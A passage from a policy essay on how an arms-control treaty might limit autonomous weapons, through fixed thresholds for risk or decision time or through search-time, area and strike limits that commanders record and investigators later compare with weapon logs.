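States have agreed on numerical limits under the convention before. Its 1996 rules on mines require at least 90 percent of the anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. Backup mechanisms must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. These limits apply to a narrow type of weapon, and manufacturers can test whether the mines meet them. It would be much harder to find one figure for everything from a ship's gun to a swarm of drones.

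A fixed limit on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of a wrong strike, would adapt better to the surroundings, because it would allow a far larger search area over the ocean than on busy land. But calculating the risk requires estimates of the sensor's error rate and the number of look-alikes. Both are uncertain in war, and a commander who wanted a larger area could choose low estimates.

A fixed limit may suit decision time better than area. The number of objects that resemble targets varies greatly between places, but operators think at about the same speed at sea as in a city. ARI's proposal for a five-second minimum relies on this consistency, and a treaty could include a similar minimum with the same exception for intercepting incoming munitions.

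The more promising approach to duration and area is for the treaty to require commanders to set limits, without specifying the figures itself. Before each launch, the commander would record how long the weapon may search, within what boundary and how many times it may strike, and explain why those limits suit that place. The figures could stay secret during the operation so that the enemy would not learn when the weapon stops. Afterwards, investigators could compare them with the weapon's log. The investigators would probably come from the commander's own government, because the December draft calls only for "internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents that may have broken the law.
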